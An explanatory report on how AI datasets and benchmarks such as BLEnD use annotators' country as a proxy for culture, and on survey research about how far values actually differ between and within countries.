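# Nationality as a Proxy for Culture in AI Evaluation

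## What does it mean to use nationality as a proxy for culture?

Companies and researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems pay people, called annotators, to label comments as offensive or harmless, or to say which of two chatbot answers is better. These judgements differ from place to place, and developers who want a system to work worldwide try to find out how. Culture is hard to record, but a person's country can be recorded with one question on a form. Many datasets therefore store a country label for each annotator, and researchers treat the answers under that label as the view of a culture. Country is then a cultural proxy, an easily recorded attribute used in place of culture. People in the field often call this attribute nationality, though the form may have asked for country of birth, citizenship or residence.

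Suppose that annotators living in Egypt rate an online comment as offensive, and a paper then reports that the comment is offensive in Egyptian culture. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) collected similar ratings for *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" (scored as zero) to "extremely offensive". Egypt's average rating was among the highest, at above 1.2, and China's was the lowest, at below 0.6. They grouped the countries into eight "geo-cultural regions" and placed Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in a region called Arab Culture. They did not make the claim in the example, but their study is detailed enough to show what someone making it would be assuming.

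### From one rating to a culture

A single rating records how one person read one comment on one day, so a researcher has to average many ratings to describe even the people recruited in Egypt. Davani and colleagues recruited 225 people there. Each rated 40 comments, five of them quality checks, from a pool of 4,554, which gives fewer than two Egyptian ratings per comment on average. The average across all comments rests on several thousand ratings, so it is stable enough to show that this group gave higher scores than the group in China, but it gives almost no support to a claim about any one comment.

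The next step, generalizing from the recruited sample to the population, is uncertain because the 225 Egyptian participants were not randomly drawn from the country's adults. They belonged to an online survey panel, had to report strong English, and rated comments written in English; 61.8% were men. *D3CODE* (2024), which released the data, lists 269 of the 516 participants in the Arab Culture region as aged 30 or under. Egyptians who read English well and answer online surveys for pay probably have more schooling and more contact with foreign media than Egyptians at large. Nobody can tell from their ratings whether they also take offence more easily. Davani and colleagues themselves raise this kind of doubt about China, where more than two thirds of the participants were between 30 and 50. They write that the low Chinese scores could reflect national norms of language use or just that pool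 of raters.

Even a perfect sample of a population would not show that its members share a culture. An average rating of 2 for a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4, can come from a population that agrees on 2 or from one that splits evenly between 0 and 4 and so has no shared view of the comment. When people do agree, the cause may be something few would call culture, such as missing the tone of a second language or being used to choosing the ends of a scale. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use the term "representation fallacy" for treating a few annotators as stand-ins for the norms of a group. In their view, an annotator's choices show that person's own relationship to a tradition rather than the tradition as a whole.

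### Two uses of the country label

Researchers use the nationality label in two main ways. One is to group human judgements, as in the Egyptian case. They can then use the grouped judgements to build a filter for offensive language or a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with accepted answers for scoring AI models. *Mind the Gesture* (2025) studied where particular hand gestures offend, across 85 countries. Finding annotators in every country would have been too complex, so the study grouped them by the United Nations' geographical subregions, called each group a cultural in-group, and collected five judgements for every pair of gesture and country. A judgement about a gesture in one country could therefore come from someone in another country in the same subregion.

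The other use of nationality is to score a model against a country. A researcher asks a language model survey questions and compares its answers with those of people surveyed in that country. The closeness of the match is called cultural alignment. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) follows a widely cited version of this procedure. It takes ten questions, on matters such as trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, and computes the average answer to each in 88 countries. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, then reduces each country's ten averages to two coordinates on a map. One axis runs from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression, the other from traditional to secular values. The model's answers go through the same calculation, and if the model lands near a country, researchers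 may conclude that it resembles that country's culture. The map shows only country averages, whereas data with grouped annotators' labels still contain each person's answer.

The country averages behind the map come from the World Values Survey (WVS) and its European sister survey. The WVS began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. In each country, its teams give a standard questionnaire to a representative sample, usually of about 1,200 people or more. The questions cover politics, religion, family, work, trust and many other topics. The seventh wave had 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science archive. An eighth wave is under way, and Alexander (2022), in *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, expects it to finish by the end of 2028.

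The World Values Survey samples adults who live in a country "regardless of their nationality, citizenship or language", so the best-known evidence on national values is about residents rather than nationals. In Egypt, its interviewers spoke to people face to face in Arabic in June and July 2018. This approach avoids many of the doubts about generalising from an English-speaking online panel to a population, but it does not show that the population shares a culture.

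### Values, knowledge and practice

How well nationality works as a proxy for culture depends on what a researcher means by culture, which researchers seldom state. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found none that defined the word explicitly; the definition was implicit in each paper's choice of data. The review separates demographic proxies, which identify whose culture is being studied (a country, a language, a religion), from semantic proxies, which identify the part of life being studied (food, etiquette, values). A study of one country's festivals uses the country as a demographic proxy and festivals as a semantic one.

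In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) use a common definition of culture from anthropology, a shared system of meanings, values and practices within a group. Other authors add shared knowledge. People who share one of these often share the others, but not always. In Egypt, for example, most people of any faith can be expected to know that Coptic Christians celebrate Christmas on 7 January, which is a public holiday. But it is mostly the Christian minority who celebrate it, so religion predicts who does far better than residence. Two neighbours who worship together may still differ in their values, including on whether a state should mark religious feasts at all.

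The country label works best for shared knowledge. States run schools, set calendars, pass laws and issue money, so people within a country learn many of the same facts. A benchmark that tests whether a model knows a country's holidays or emergency number can reasonably use the country as its unit. The label fits food less well, since dishes belong to regions and cross borders.

A nationality label is often too coarse to capture cultural practices. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, give the example of Americans in the Midwest who say "pop" where others say "soda". The label "United States" hides that difference. Zhou and colleagues argue that national identity is only one level of identity, alongside local communities and even the roles people take up in a single conversation. Researchers who accept this view still tend to sample by country, because the data come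 organized that way. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) treats culture as a dynamic intersection of shared knowledge and social practice, but draws on a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries. That definition gives no reason to sample by country, though the survey may still be a good one.

Whether nationality is a good proxy for values is contested. Common schools, laws and news media could plausibly make the values of people in a country more alike, while religion, class, age and region make them differ. Only measurement can settle how much values differ between countries, and that requires being clear about what to measure.

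### What the label has to capture

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measure captures the concept its users say it measures. They distinguish it from reliability, which is consistency across repeated measurements. Nguyen and Ahmad, following the classic texts on testing, write that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. A country label is very reliable, since an annotator who is asked twice where she lives will almost always give the same answer, but this consistency is not evidence that the label captures her culture.

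Evidence for validity would have two parts. People with the same label would have to resemble one another, on whatever the researcher means by culture, more than they resemble people with other labels. And the resemblance would have to come from culture rather than from, say, the way a panel company recruits. A single number expresses much of the former. It is the between-country share, the fraction of all variation in answers that lies between country averages:

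between-country share = between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + within-country variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Statisticians call the share of variance that lies between countries the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if all countries have the same average and 1 if everyone within each country gives the same answer but the countries differ.

Two equally large countries might average 3.0 and 3.4 on a five-point scale, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is then 3.2, and each country lies 0.2 away from it, so the between-country variance is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The within-country variance is 1. Differences between the countries therefore account for 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, of the total variance. If answers follow a normal distribution, a random person from the higher country outscores a random person from the lower one about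 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone guessing a person's country from their answer would be right about 58% of the time.

The gap between these countries would still be highly significant in a statistical test, because with 1,200 respondents in each, 0.4 is almost ten times its standard error. A reader who learns that two countries differ "significantly" learns that their averages differ, but very little about any person in either country.

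A small share can still matter, however. Suppose a platform hides whatever a user would rate above 4. On the same assumptions, about 16% of people in the lower country and 27% in the higher one would give such a rating, a difference that a company setting one policy per country has good reason to consider. The share also depends on how well the question measures the underlying attitude. Careless answers and passing moods add to the variation within countries, so a noisy question makes the share look smaller than it would be for the attitude itself. If half of the within-country variance in the example were such noise, the share without it would be about 7%.

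### From the country back to the person

Developers who have a country average are often tempted to apply it to individual users. Inferring what a person thinks or does from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy, because data on areas and groups used to be called "ecological" data. The mistake is mild in the two-country example, where assuming that a person from the country with the higher average will outscore a person from the other country is wrong about 39% of the time. It can be far worse when the inference is about how two traits are related.

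*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the standard demonstration that a correlation across groups can differ from the correlation across individuals. In the 1930 US census, about 10% of foreign-born residents aged ten or over were illiterate, compared with about 3% of the native-born, so foreign birth and illiteracy had a small positive correlation among individuals (0.118). Across states, however, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was −0.526, because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. Someone who had only the state figures could wrongly conclude that immigrants were more likely to be literate than the native-born.

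Robinson also found stronger correlations when he used larger areas. Merging the states into nine divisions changed the correlation from −0.526 to −0.619. A researcher who merges Egypt, Qatar and the Emirates into one region may likewise see a stronger pattern, even though the individuals are the same.

His algebra shows how the between-country share enters. Let *s* be that share, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same for both traits. Let *r* be the correlation among all individuals and *w* the average correlation among individuals within a country. The correlation between country averages is then

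(*r* − (1 − *s*) × *w*) ÷ *s*

With many countries and the same share as in the two-country example, exactly 1/26, the correlation between country averages is 26*r* − 25*w*. If two traits have no correlation within countries and a correlation of only 0.03 among individuals overall, their country averages correlate at 0.78. The smaller the share, the less a strong correlation between country averages implies about individuals.

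Davani and colleagues report that participants gave higher offence ratings in countries that score higher on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's national measure of individualism. This pattern among countries does not imply that an individualistic Egyptian takes offence more easily than her less individualistic neighbour. In management research, where such scores have long been popular, *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* (2014) blames the confusion of national patterns with individual ones for invalid theories and for stereotypes that persist among practitioners. Language models can reproduce the same error when researchers use them in place of survey respondents, a method known as silicon sampling. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports, from a comparison with the European Social Survey, that models asked to answer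 as a person relied on assumptions about that person's country.

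## How widely do AI datasets use country as culture, and why?

Researchers who study culture in language technology usually identify a culture by language or place, and estimates of how often they use place vary. Adilazuarda and colleagues surveyed 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 and report that 37 used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both. It is unclear whether the 17 are also included in the other two figures. If they are, 37 papers (41%) used region and 55 used region or language. If not, 54 papers (60%) used region and only one paper used neither. The first reading fits better with their remark that "most" studies used one or the other. "Region" in this count often means a country, but it also includes the Jakarta area and groupings as wide as Europe.

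Zhou and colleagues read 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 that explicitly mention culture, a sample they call illustrative rather than exhaustive. They found that 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture. They were mainly interested in the limitations that authors state about their own work, and about 37% of the papers criticised their own choice of proxy. That figure covers all 57 papers, so it doesn't show how many of those that used nationality criticised that choice.

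*CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count and has the lowest figure for country. It covers 378 papers published up to the end of 2025 and records one main proxy for each. The main proxy was language in 72.8% of papers, a country or region in 22.2%, and something else in 5%.

### Why the counts differ

The reviews looked at different kinds of paper, so these figures are not evidence that the use of country has declined. Chakraborty and colleagues drew mostly on the ACL Anthology, the archive of the main computational linguistics conferences, and kept only papers that offered a new dataset or method. That rule could easily exclude a study that only measures the cultural alignment of existing models using the World Values Survey, and could admit work on translation and dialect, where language is the natural unit. Adilazuarda and colleagues covered only language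 models and searched for "values", "moral", "norms" and "ethics" as well as "culture", which probably brought in more research built on national surveys.

The rule for classifying papers matters at least as much. AlKhamissi and colleagues list BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), among the benchmarks that treat nations as cultures. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites BLEnD as a case of language serving as a "flat proxy" for culture. Both descriptions are accurate, since BLEnD asks about Algeria in Arabic and takes its answers from Algerians. A reviewer who may record only one main proxy has to leave out either the language or the country, so the 22.2% probably understates how many papers rely on a country somewhere in their design.

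The reviews more strongly support a looser conclusion, that between a fifth and three fifths of papers on culture use place as a proxy, that language is at least about as common, and that few papers rely mainly on anything else. Adilazuarda and colleagues add that researchers studying religion, race or gender usually examine how models stereotype a group and seldom examine the group's own culture. They also note that researchers have mostly taken their categories from Western debates about diversity, so caste, for example, gets little attention.

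### Twenty benchmarks read closely

AlKhamissi and colleagues drew on anthropological work on culture to look for six weaknesses in 20 benchmarks they chose by hand. One weakness is using the nation-state as a proxy for culture, which they found in BLEnD, CDEval, CulturalAtlas, LLM-GLOBE, SeaExam and X-FACTR. SeaExam, a test for Southeast Asia, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. LLM-GLOBE, which adapts a survey framework for comparing values, treats Arabic as a sign of "Middle Eastern culture" and so overlooks Arabic speakers who live elsewhere.

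AlKhamissi and colleagues draw their objection in principle from the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson, who argued that states are political constructions. Colonial history, migration and economic change shaped them, and a border does not necessarily enclose a single way of life. AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to treat the nation as one layer among several rather than drop it, and they accept that it remains useful for regulation and for some comparisons.

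The count of six benchmarks out of twenty does not measure how common the practice is, because several of the chosen benchmarks, such as BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, test for social stereotypes and have no reason to divide people by country. The classification is also a matter of judgement. NormAd tests models on etiquette in 75 countries, yet AlKhamissi and colleagues do not mark it for this weakness. They mark 16 of the 21 rows in their summary table for another weakness, letting a few annotators represent a whole group. BLEnD has both weaknesses, and its construction is documented well enough to show how they arise.

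### How a country enters a dataset: the case of BLEnD

Myung and colleagues wanted to test whether language models know everyday things that people seldom write down, such as what schoolchildren snack on or which sports they play. They first chose 13 languages that differ in how much digital text exists for training models. They also wanted at least one author from each place to check the data, and had one for every place except North Korea, where a South Korean specialist in North Korean language did the checking. The final list of 16 places has 13 countries and three regions within countries (West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria), so Indonesia appears both as a whole and through West Java.

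At least two people from each place then wrote 10 to 15 questions in each of six categories: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. The team removed duplicates and any question that made sense for only one country. They turned the remaining 500 into templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", replaced "your country" with each place's name, and had native speakers translate the result. This makes the country part of the question rather than just a fact about the annotator, so an Ethiopian annotator is asked what is common in Ethiopia, not in her city or her church.

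To answer the questions, the team recruited native speakers from each place who had spent more than half their lives there, although they could not fully apply this rule to North Korea. The rule allows emigrants, such as a 30-year-old who left Iran at 16. The team found annotators for eight of the places through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online research, and recruited directly for the other eight. Five people answered each question, giving up to three answers each. When someone chose "I don't know", the team discarded the response and asked another person, until they had five usable answers or more than five people had said they did not know.

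One or two reviewers from each place then deleted answers that missed the point and merged different wordings of the same answer, such as "go to bed" and "sleep". After this, the most popular answer to a question had an average of 3.16 votes out of a possible five. This figure tends to overstate agreement because each person could name three things.

BLEnD uses these votes to score models in two formats. In the short-answer format, a model is right if its answer matches any annotator's answer. In the multiple-choice format, the right answer is the one with the most votes, and the three wrong options are other places' answers to the same question. Myung and colleagues left questions out of this format if every answer had a single vote, since these had no typical answer. This makes the test cleaner, but it also excludes the topics on which a country's annotators disagreed most.

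With only five annotators, a minority's answer can win the vote. Suppose 60% of a population would give one answer, 40% would give another, and each annotator is a random member of the population who names just one. The less common answer will win about 32% of the time, and the benchmark will then mark a model wrong for giving the majority's answer. With an 80–20 split, this happens about 6% of the time. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, five random people will include none of its members 59% of the time. Real panels are not random, and Myung and colleagues acknowledge that their five annotators sometimes came from the same locality.

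They also counted how many words the answers from each pair of places had in common. The overlap was highest between Indonesia and West Java, and it was also high between the United States and the United Kingdom and between Spain and Mexico. Places with shared history gave similar answers, which suggests that the labels reflect something real. But the comparison leaves out the overlap between annotators from the same place, so it can't show whether two Greeks agree with each other much more than a Greek agrees with a Spaniard.

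### From 16 places to 33

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of a language and a place for a competition in which 62 teams submitted final entries. The organiser for each new pair recruited five local speakers who had spent at least half their lives there. The organisers used Prolific for Japan, France and Australia, where the platform has many participants, and recruited directly elsewhere.

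Most of the questions were reused. For most new pairs, the team translated the English versions. For Australia, Ecuador and three Arab countries, it adapted existing questions by changing the country, so "What is the most common snack for school children in the U.S.?" became a question about Australia. This makes scores comparable, but it also means people from the first 16 places decided what counts as everyday life in the rest. Annotators could reply that a question did not apply to their culture, as a Bulgarian might when asked about the Mid-Autumn Festival, but they had no comparable way to point out that a question about Bulgarian life was missing.

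The extension ties culture less closely to country in one respect, because Singapore now appears four times, in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the organisers used as a baseline, got 85.2% of the short answers right in English, 80.8% in Mandarin, 76.6% in Malay and 65.2% in Tamil. A single score for Singapore would hide these differences. But a model may simply be worse at Tamil, so the differences don't measure cultural distance. The scoring software also distorts the results because it matches word forms. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers, their score was 18 percentage points higher than the software's.

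The multiple-choice format no longer separates good systems well. GPT-4.1, by then an old model, averaged 92.7% on the new places, and the best entry reached 94.8%. On the original data, some teams had perfect short-answer scores for China, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that newer models had trained on the version published in 2024. The team that came third in the multiple-choice ranking told its models to favour "nationally salient norms when regional variation exists". This suits a test that rewards the most popular answer in each place, but in a product it would give the wrong answer to a user from a region with different habits.

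### Why researchers choose country

AI datasets use country as a proxy for culture largely for practical reasons. Prolific and similar companies ask people where they live when they sign up, so researchers can filter participants by country. The major values surveys sample by country, so a team that wants to compare its annotators or its model with survey data needs country labels too. Questions about religion or ethnic origin are more sensitive, and European data protection law puts both in a special category with stricter rules than those for country of residence.

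Using country also lets a dataset cover much of the world with few people. Once the templates exist, adding a place to BLEnD takes an organiser, a translation and five annotators, so 33 places need about 165 annotators. Dividing each place into three regions and two age groups would take 990, even with only five for each combination. Zhou and colleagues describe nationality and surveys as "tractable ways of achieving large scale", and the figures in *CULTUREMINE* fit this description. Chakraborty and colleagues report that 50 of the papers using geography, and 235 of those using language, covered ten groups or fewer. If they recorded the groups for every paper, about 40% of the geographic papers covered more than ten groups, compared with about 15% of the language papers. Researchers seem to use places particularly when they want breadth.

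A better reason than convenience for using country is that many of the decisions a benchmark informs are national. Companies launch products country by country and must obey each country's laws on speech, medicine and advertising. Software makers have long adapted their products to combinations of language and country, and the codes in the extended BLEnD, such as "ar-EG" for Arabic in Egypt, follow the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues, who are critical of nationality as a boundary for culture, recommend that researchers think of much of their work as localization, the adaptation of a product to a defined audience. Country is the right unit for one of their examples, an image generator that should show the local currency when it draws money.

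Country labels can also reveal differences that language labels hide. In the original BLEnD study, GPT-4 scored 31.6 percentage points higher on South Korea than on North Korea, although both sets of questions were available in Korean. The size of this gap is uncertain because the North Korean panel was hard to recruit, but reviewers who examined a sample of GPT-4's mistakes about North Korea found that it often answered from a South Korean point of view. A benchmark with a single entry for "Korean culture" could not have shown this.

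Finally, a crude label may be enough to expose a large inequality. The models that Myung and colleagues tested averaged 79.2% on short-answer questions about the United States and 12.2% on those about Ethiopia, asked in Amharic. Part of this gap reflects weak Amharic, since the models did better on Ethiopia in English, but choosing five different Ethiopian annotators seems unlikely to have closed it. Adilazuarda and colleagues call it "sociologically problematic" to contrast one country's data with a supposedly uniform West, but still consider the approach useful for showing how poorly models represent non-Western life.

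### Why papers admit the problem and keep the method

This defence supports claims about large gaps between places, but not the claim that a benchmark describes a culture. Many researchers know this. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, 28% of papers conceded that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within groups. Yet Zhou and colleagues judge that the field has made little progress on such limitations.

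One reason may be that researchers more often regret covering too few cultures, a limitation that 40% of papers in the same sample reported. This is easier to fix, because a team can add countries without changing how it draws boundaries between cultures. Chakraborty and colleagues analysed plans for future work and likewise found that researchers want both to include more languages and cultures and to stop treating each culture as uniform. With a fixed budget, these aims compete, because recruiting annotators in a new country leaves fewer to measure how much people disagree within the countries a team already covers.

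BLEnD shows how adding countries tends to take priority over sampling each one better. In 2024, Myung and colleagues wrote that recruiting more annotators per country, from more varied regions, would be their "most immediate future work". Two years later, the extended version covered twice as many places but still used five annotators for each new one. Keeping the same procedure made sense because it made the new scores comparable with the old, but it also preserved the original sampling weakness. This comparability becomes more valuable with every country a team adds.

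Researchers can acknowledge in a paragraph that country is an imperfect proxy for culture, but doing so rarely changes how they word their results. Myung and colleagues state near the end of their paper that they do not claim to fully represent all the speakers of any language or region. Yet in the introduction they report scores for questions about "United States (US) culture" and "Ethiopian (ET) culture". A reader who sees only those scores will take the answers of five people per question to represent the culture of a country of more than a hundred million.

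## Do national borders match differences in values?

Researchers have spent almost fifty years measuring how closely values follow national borders. Much of this work goes back to a survey from the 1960s, in which IBM asked its employees in many countries about their morale. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede reused the answers for *Culture's Consequences* (1980). He averaged them by country and looked for questions whose averages rose and fell together. This gave him four dimensions of national culture, and later work added a fifth, long-term orientation.

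Power distance is the extent to which people with little power accept inequality as normal. Individualism is a preference for acting as an individual and looking after one's own interests rather than those of a close group. Masculinity, in Hofstede's usage, means putting success, assertiveness and competition above good relationships, care for the weak and quality of life. Uncertainty avoidance is how nervous people get in unclear or unpredictable situations. Each country has one score on each dimension.

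Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, point out that Hofstede chose his questions from what IBM had happened to ask, so nobody can be certain that they capture the most important differences. But Hofstede's national scores were easy to look up, and researchers began to infer people's values from their nationality. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, mention one study that measured managers' cultural background by their citizenship and another that sorted participants into high and low power distance by country of origin. They also describe how authors add a paragraph on the limits of national scores and then use them anyway, a habit that AI researchers share.

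### Shares among individuals

Taras and colleagues write that country can stand for culture only if values vary little within countries and a lot between them. The between-country share, the fraction of all variation in answers that lies between country averages, tests both conditions. Taras and colleagues report that Hofstede acknowledged a share of 4.2% in his survey data, and that Gerhart and Fang found 1 to 7% for the questions behind his dimensions when they reanalysed the data in 2005. At 4.2%, knowing an employee's country reduces the typical error in guessing their answer by only about 2%.

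Single survey questions are noisy, so the share for the underlying attitudes was probably somewhat higher. The respondents also all worked for IBM, often in similar jobs, which may have narrowed the differences between countries as well as those within them.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten types of value, including power, tradition, conformity, benevolence and self-direction. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three datasets that measure values in different ways. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two used representative samples, one of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and one of 84,887 people in the 62 countries then available in the World Values Survey. People in different countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most, and values concerning autonomy, relatedness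 and competence ranked high almost everywhere. Only conformity showed the pattern expected if values were a system of meanings shared within each country.

Fischer and Schwartz tested two other explanations for this result and ruled out both. The first is that people judge themselves against their compatriots, so an obedient person in a very obedient country gives a middling answer and the difference between countries disappears. The second is that people in different countries use rating scales differently.

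Later authors give different ranges for the share of variation in Schwartz's values that lies between countries. Smith and Bond give 6 to 26%, depending on the type of value. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, give 2 to 12% "on average", and this averaging may explain their narrower range. In both ranges, roughly three quarters or more of the variation lies within countries.

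Even where country accounts for little of the variation in abstract values, people in different countries may apply those values differently. Hanel and colleagues asked students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a given value mattered and how people acted in them. Students in different countries often thought of different behaviour, though a second study found that participants could usually recognise which value a foreign example illustrated. Hanel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Turkish respondents valued equality as much as other Europeans did but endorsed equality between men and women less strongly. Country may therefore predict people's judgements of particular cases better than it predicts how important they consider a principle.

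Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated how much of the variation in answers to 243 World Values Survey questions was between countries, and grouped many of the questions by topic. In data from 59 countries, the between-country share averaged 31% for questions about sexuality, 26% for religion, 17% for corruption and for migration, 13% for the economy, and 9% for science and technology. The importance of family hardly varied between countries. A single figure for "values" therefore hides large differences between topics, but even on sexuality, people differed more within countries than between them.

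Because a share is hard to picture, *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) reports overlap instead, which is the percentage of responses that two groups' distributions have in common. It compares every pair of 60 countries on 22 measures from the World Values Survey, including Schwartz's ten values, trust and moral attitudes. On average, two countries overlapped by 84%. Two normal distributions overlap by that much when their averages are 0.4 standard deviations apart, the same gap as in the two-country example at the start of this report.

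Trust in science, for example, is higher in Yemen than in the United States by about half a standard deviation. The difference is highly statistically significant, yet 80% of the responses overlap. The largest differences concerned whether homosexuality, abortion and similar matters are ever justifiable. Overlap fell as low as 6%, with Pakistan at one end and the Netherlands and Sweden at the other. Nationality predicts a good deal about an individual in such a comparison, but very few pairs of countries differ this much on anything in the survey.

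### Occupation and class as rivals to country

If country explains so little, some other grouping might explain more. Taras and colleagues looked for one by combining 558 publications that had used Hofstede's dimensions or close equivalents. Few gave data on individuals, so they analyzed sample averages. A survey of 150 bank clerks in Turkey, for example, would contribute one average per dimension. They sorted the samples into 32 countries and regions, counting the Arab countries as one region, and found that 16 to 21% of the variation in these averages was between countries.

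This share is about four or five times Hofstede's own figure, but the two are not comparable because Taras and colleagues analyzed sample averages, and averaging removes most of the variation among individuals. The 79 to 84% of variation they found within countries is between samples, such as students and managers in the same country, or people surveyed in different decades. They conclude that national averages are poor estimates of an individual's values. Their data support this indirectly, because individuals vary even more than sample averages do.

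Taras and colleagues then sorted the samples into seven occupational categories: workers, clerks, professionals, middle managers, top managers, students and graduate students. Occupation accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, and for more of the variation in individualism than country did. Country accounted for more of the variation in masculinity (18.5% against 12.8%). They still prefer occupation for masculinity because it has the higher F-statistic (18.3 against 6.2), a measure that favours groupings with few categories. That is reasonable for someone who wants a classification with few categories, but someone choosing one fact to record about each annotator would want the better predictor, which for masculinity was country.

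Social class gave results similar to occupation, which was expected because Taras and colleagues had largely inferred class from occupation. Gender and age were poor ways of grouping values. They argue that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They accept that country may still be the best grouping for language, food or traditions.

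Some of Taras and colleagues' other results are harder to interpret. When they grouped samples by the country's economic freedom or long-term unemployment, the groups accounted for nearly half of the variation in power distance. But these are characteristics of countries, and a grouping that puts whole countries together cannot explain more variation than the same countries taken separately. Economic freedom could outperform country only if they matched each sample to conditions in its own period, had already merged some countries into regions, or had fuller data for some samples than for others. The result may reflect change over time and the influence of national institutions as much as the weakness of country as a category.

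In data from individuals, country is a weak predictor of a person's values but a stronger one than income, education, age, gender or religious denomination. Hanel, Maio and Manstead found that the values of two income groups overlapped by 96% on average, as did those of two education groups and two age groups. The overlap was 97% between men and women, about 90% between religious denominations and 84% between countries. The income comparison is limited because respondents placed themselves relative to others in their own country, and the analysis then pooled each income group across all 60 countries. The study also covered different values from those studied by Taras and colleagues and did not measure occupation. But its results come from 86,272 individual respondents rather than from sample averages, so they are the better guide to how much a researcher can infer about a person from a group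 label.

### The defence of national culture

Defenders of national culture accept that people within a country differ widely, but do not think this undermines the concept. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, argue that culture is by definition collective, so focusing on individual differences contradicts the concept. One person's answer reflects temperament, personal history and mood as well as anything shared with compatriots. Averaging many answers cancels out random variation and leaves the nation's central tendency, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation".

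They compare national culture to a gravitational field. A nation draws its members towards a common centre as they grow up, though other forces act on them too. Subcultures have their own pull, but they vary only within limits set by the national culture. On this view, eccentric individuals and distinctive minorities don't disprove the existence of a national culture.

Akaliyski and colleagues found evidence in the World Values Survey that national borders match differences in values. Individuals' values clustered in concentric circles around a national centre. When they averaged the answers within towns or sub-national regions, nations accounted for most of the variation among those averages. Various groups within five large countries also formed distinct national clusters. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, along with a range of demographic categories, explained a negligible amount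 of variation beyond what nations already explained.

This last result is weaker than it may appear, because religion and language overlap with nationality. Most Poles are Catholic and most Thais are Buddhist, so religion can explain a good deal by itself and still add little to an analysis that already includes nation. The result shows that adding a broad religious label to country labels is unlikely to improve predictions of values by much on average, but it does not show that nationality rather than religion causes the differences.

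National scores can also be useful even when a country's people disagree in their values. Smith and Bond report that Schwartz came to describe societal culture as something researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from its manifestations, such as practices, symbols and people's values. Smith and Bond therefore treat national scores as indicators of an underlying structure that may also appear in schools, family relations, organisations and laws. For instance, a country's schools could be strongly hierarchical even if many of its citizens disliked hierarchy.

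Smith and Bond think the best argument for national scores is that they predict other facts about nations. They cite a meta-analysis that found 87 significant nation-level relationships between individualism and other measures, with an average effect size of 0.46. The average would presumably be lower if it included non-significant relationships, but a meaningless measure would be unlikely to predict so many independent outcomes. Smith and Bond also make clear that the scores cannot be used to predict the behaviour of individuals.

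Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, use this distinction to separate two fields. Cross-cultural psychology studies how culture shapes individual minds. Comparative culturology, their name for the tradition that Hofstede began, studies how societies differ, and its dimensions are group-level constructs. They argue that the two fields need different methods of validation, so a critic cannot refute a national dimension just by showing that its components do not correlate among individuals. By the same reasoning, evidence that a score is valid for Japan as a society does not show that it describes a particular Japanese annotator.

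### Regions and ethnic groups in Africa

If nations are real cultural units, grouping smaller regions by the similarity of their values alone should reproduce national borders. Minkov and Hofstede (2012) tested this in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* with World Values Survey data from 299 regions in 28 countries across East and Southeast Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the English-speaking world. They compared the regions' average answers to 26 questions about values, then used a clustering procedure to join the most similar regions into larger and larger groups.

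Africa was an especially hard test because colonial powers drew many of its borders with little regard for the people living there. Even so, 58 of the 64 regions in the seven African countries grouped with other regions of the same country. The six exceptions were three of the 13 regions in Burkina Faso and three of the nine in Zambia. Decades of shared government and schooling could have produced this pattern even where a border was originally arbitrary.

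van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, accepts the logic of the test but doubts that administrative regions are the right units. Suppose that a country has two ethnic groups with very different values, and that both are spread evenly over two regions. Each region's average will equal the national average, so the regions will cluster together however deeply the two groups disagree. The number of regions also had little to do with diversity, since the analysis used 12 for Rwanda, which is small and fairly homogeneous, and five for Ethiopia, which is large and diverse.

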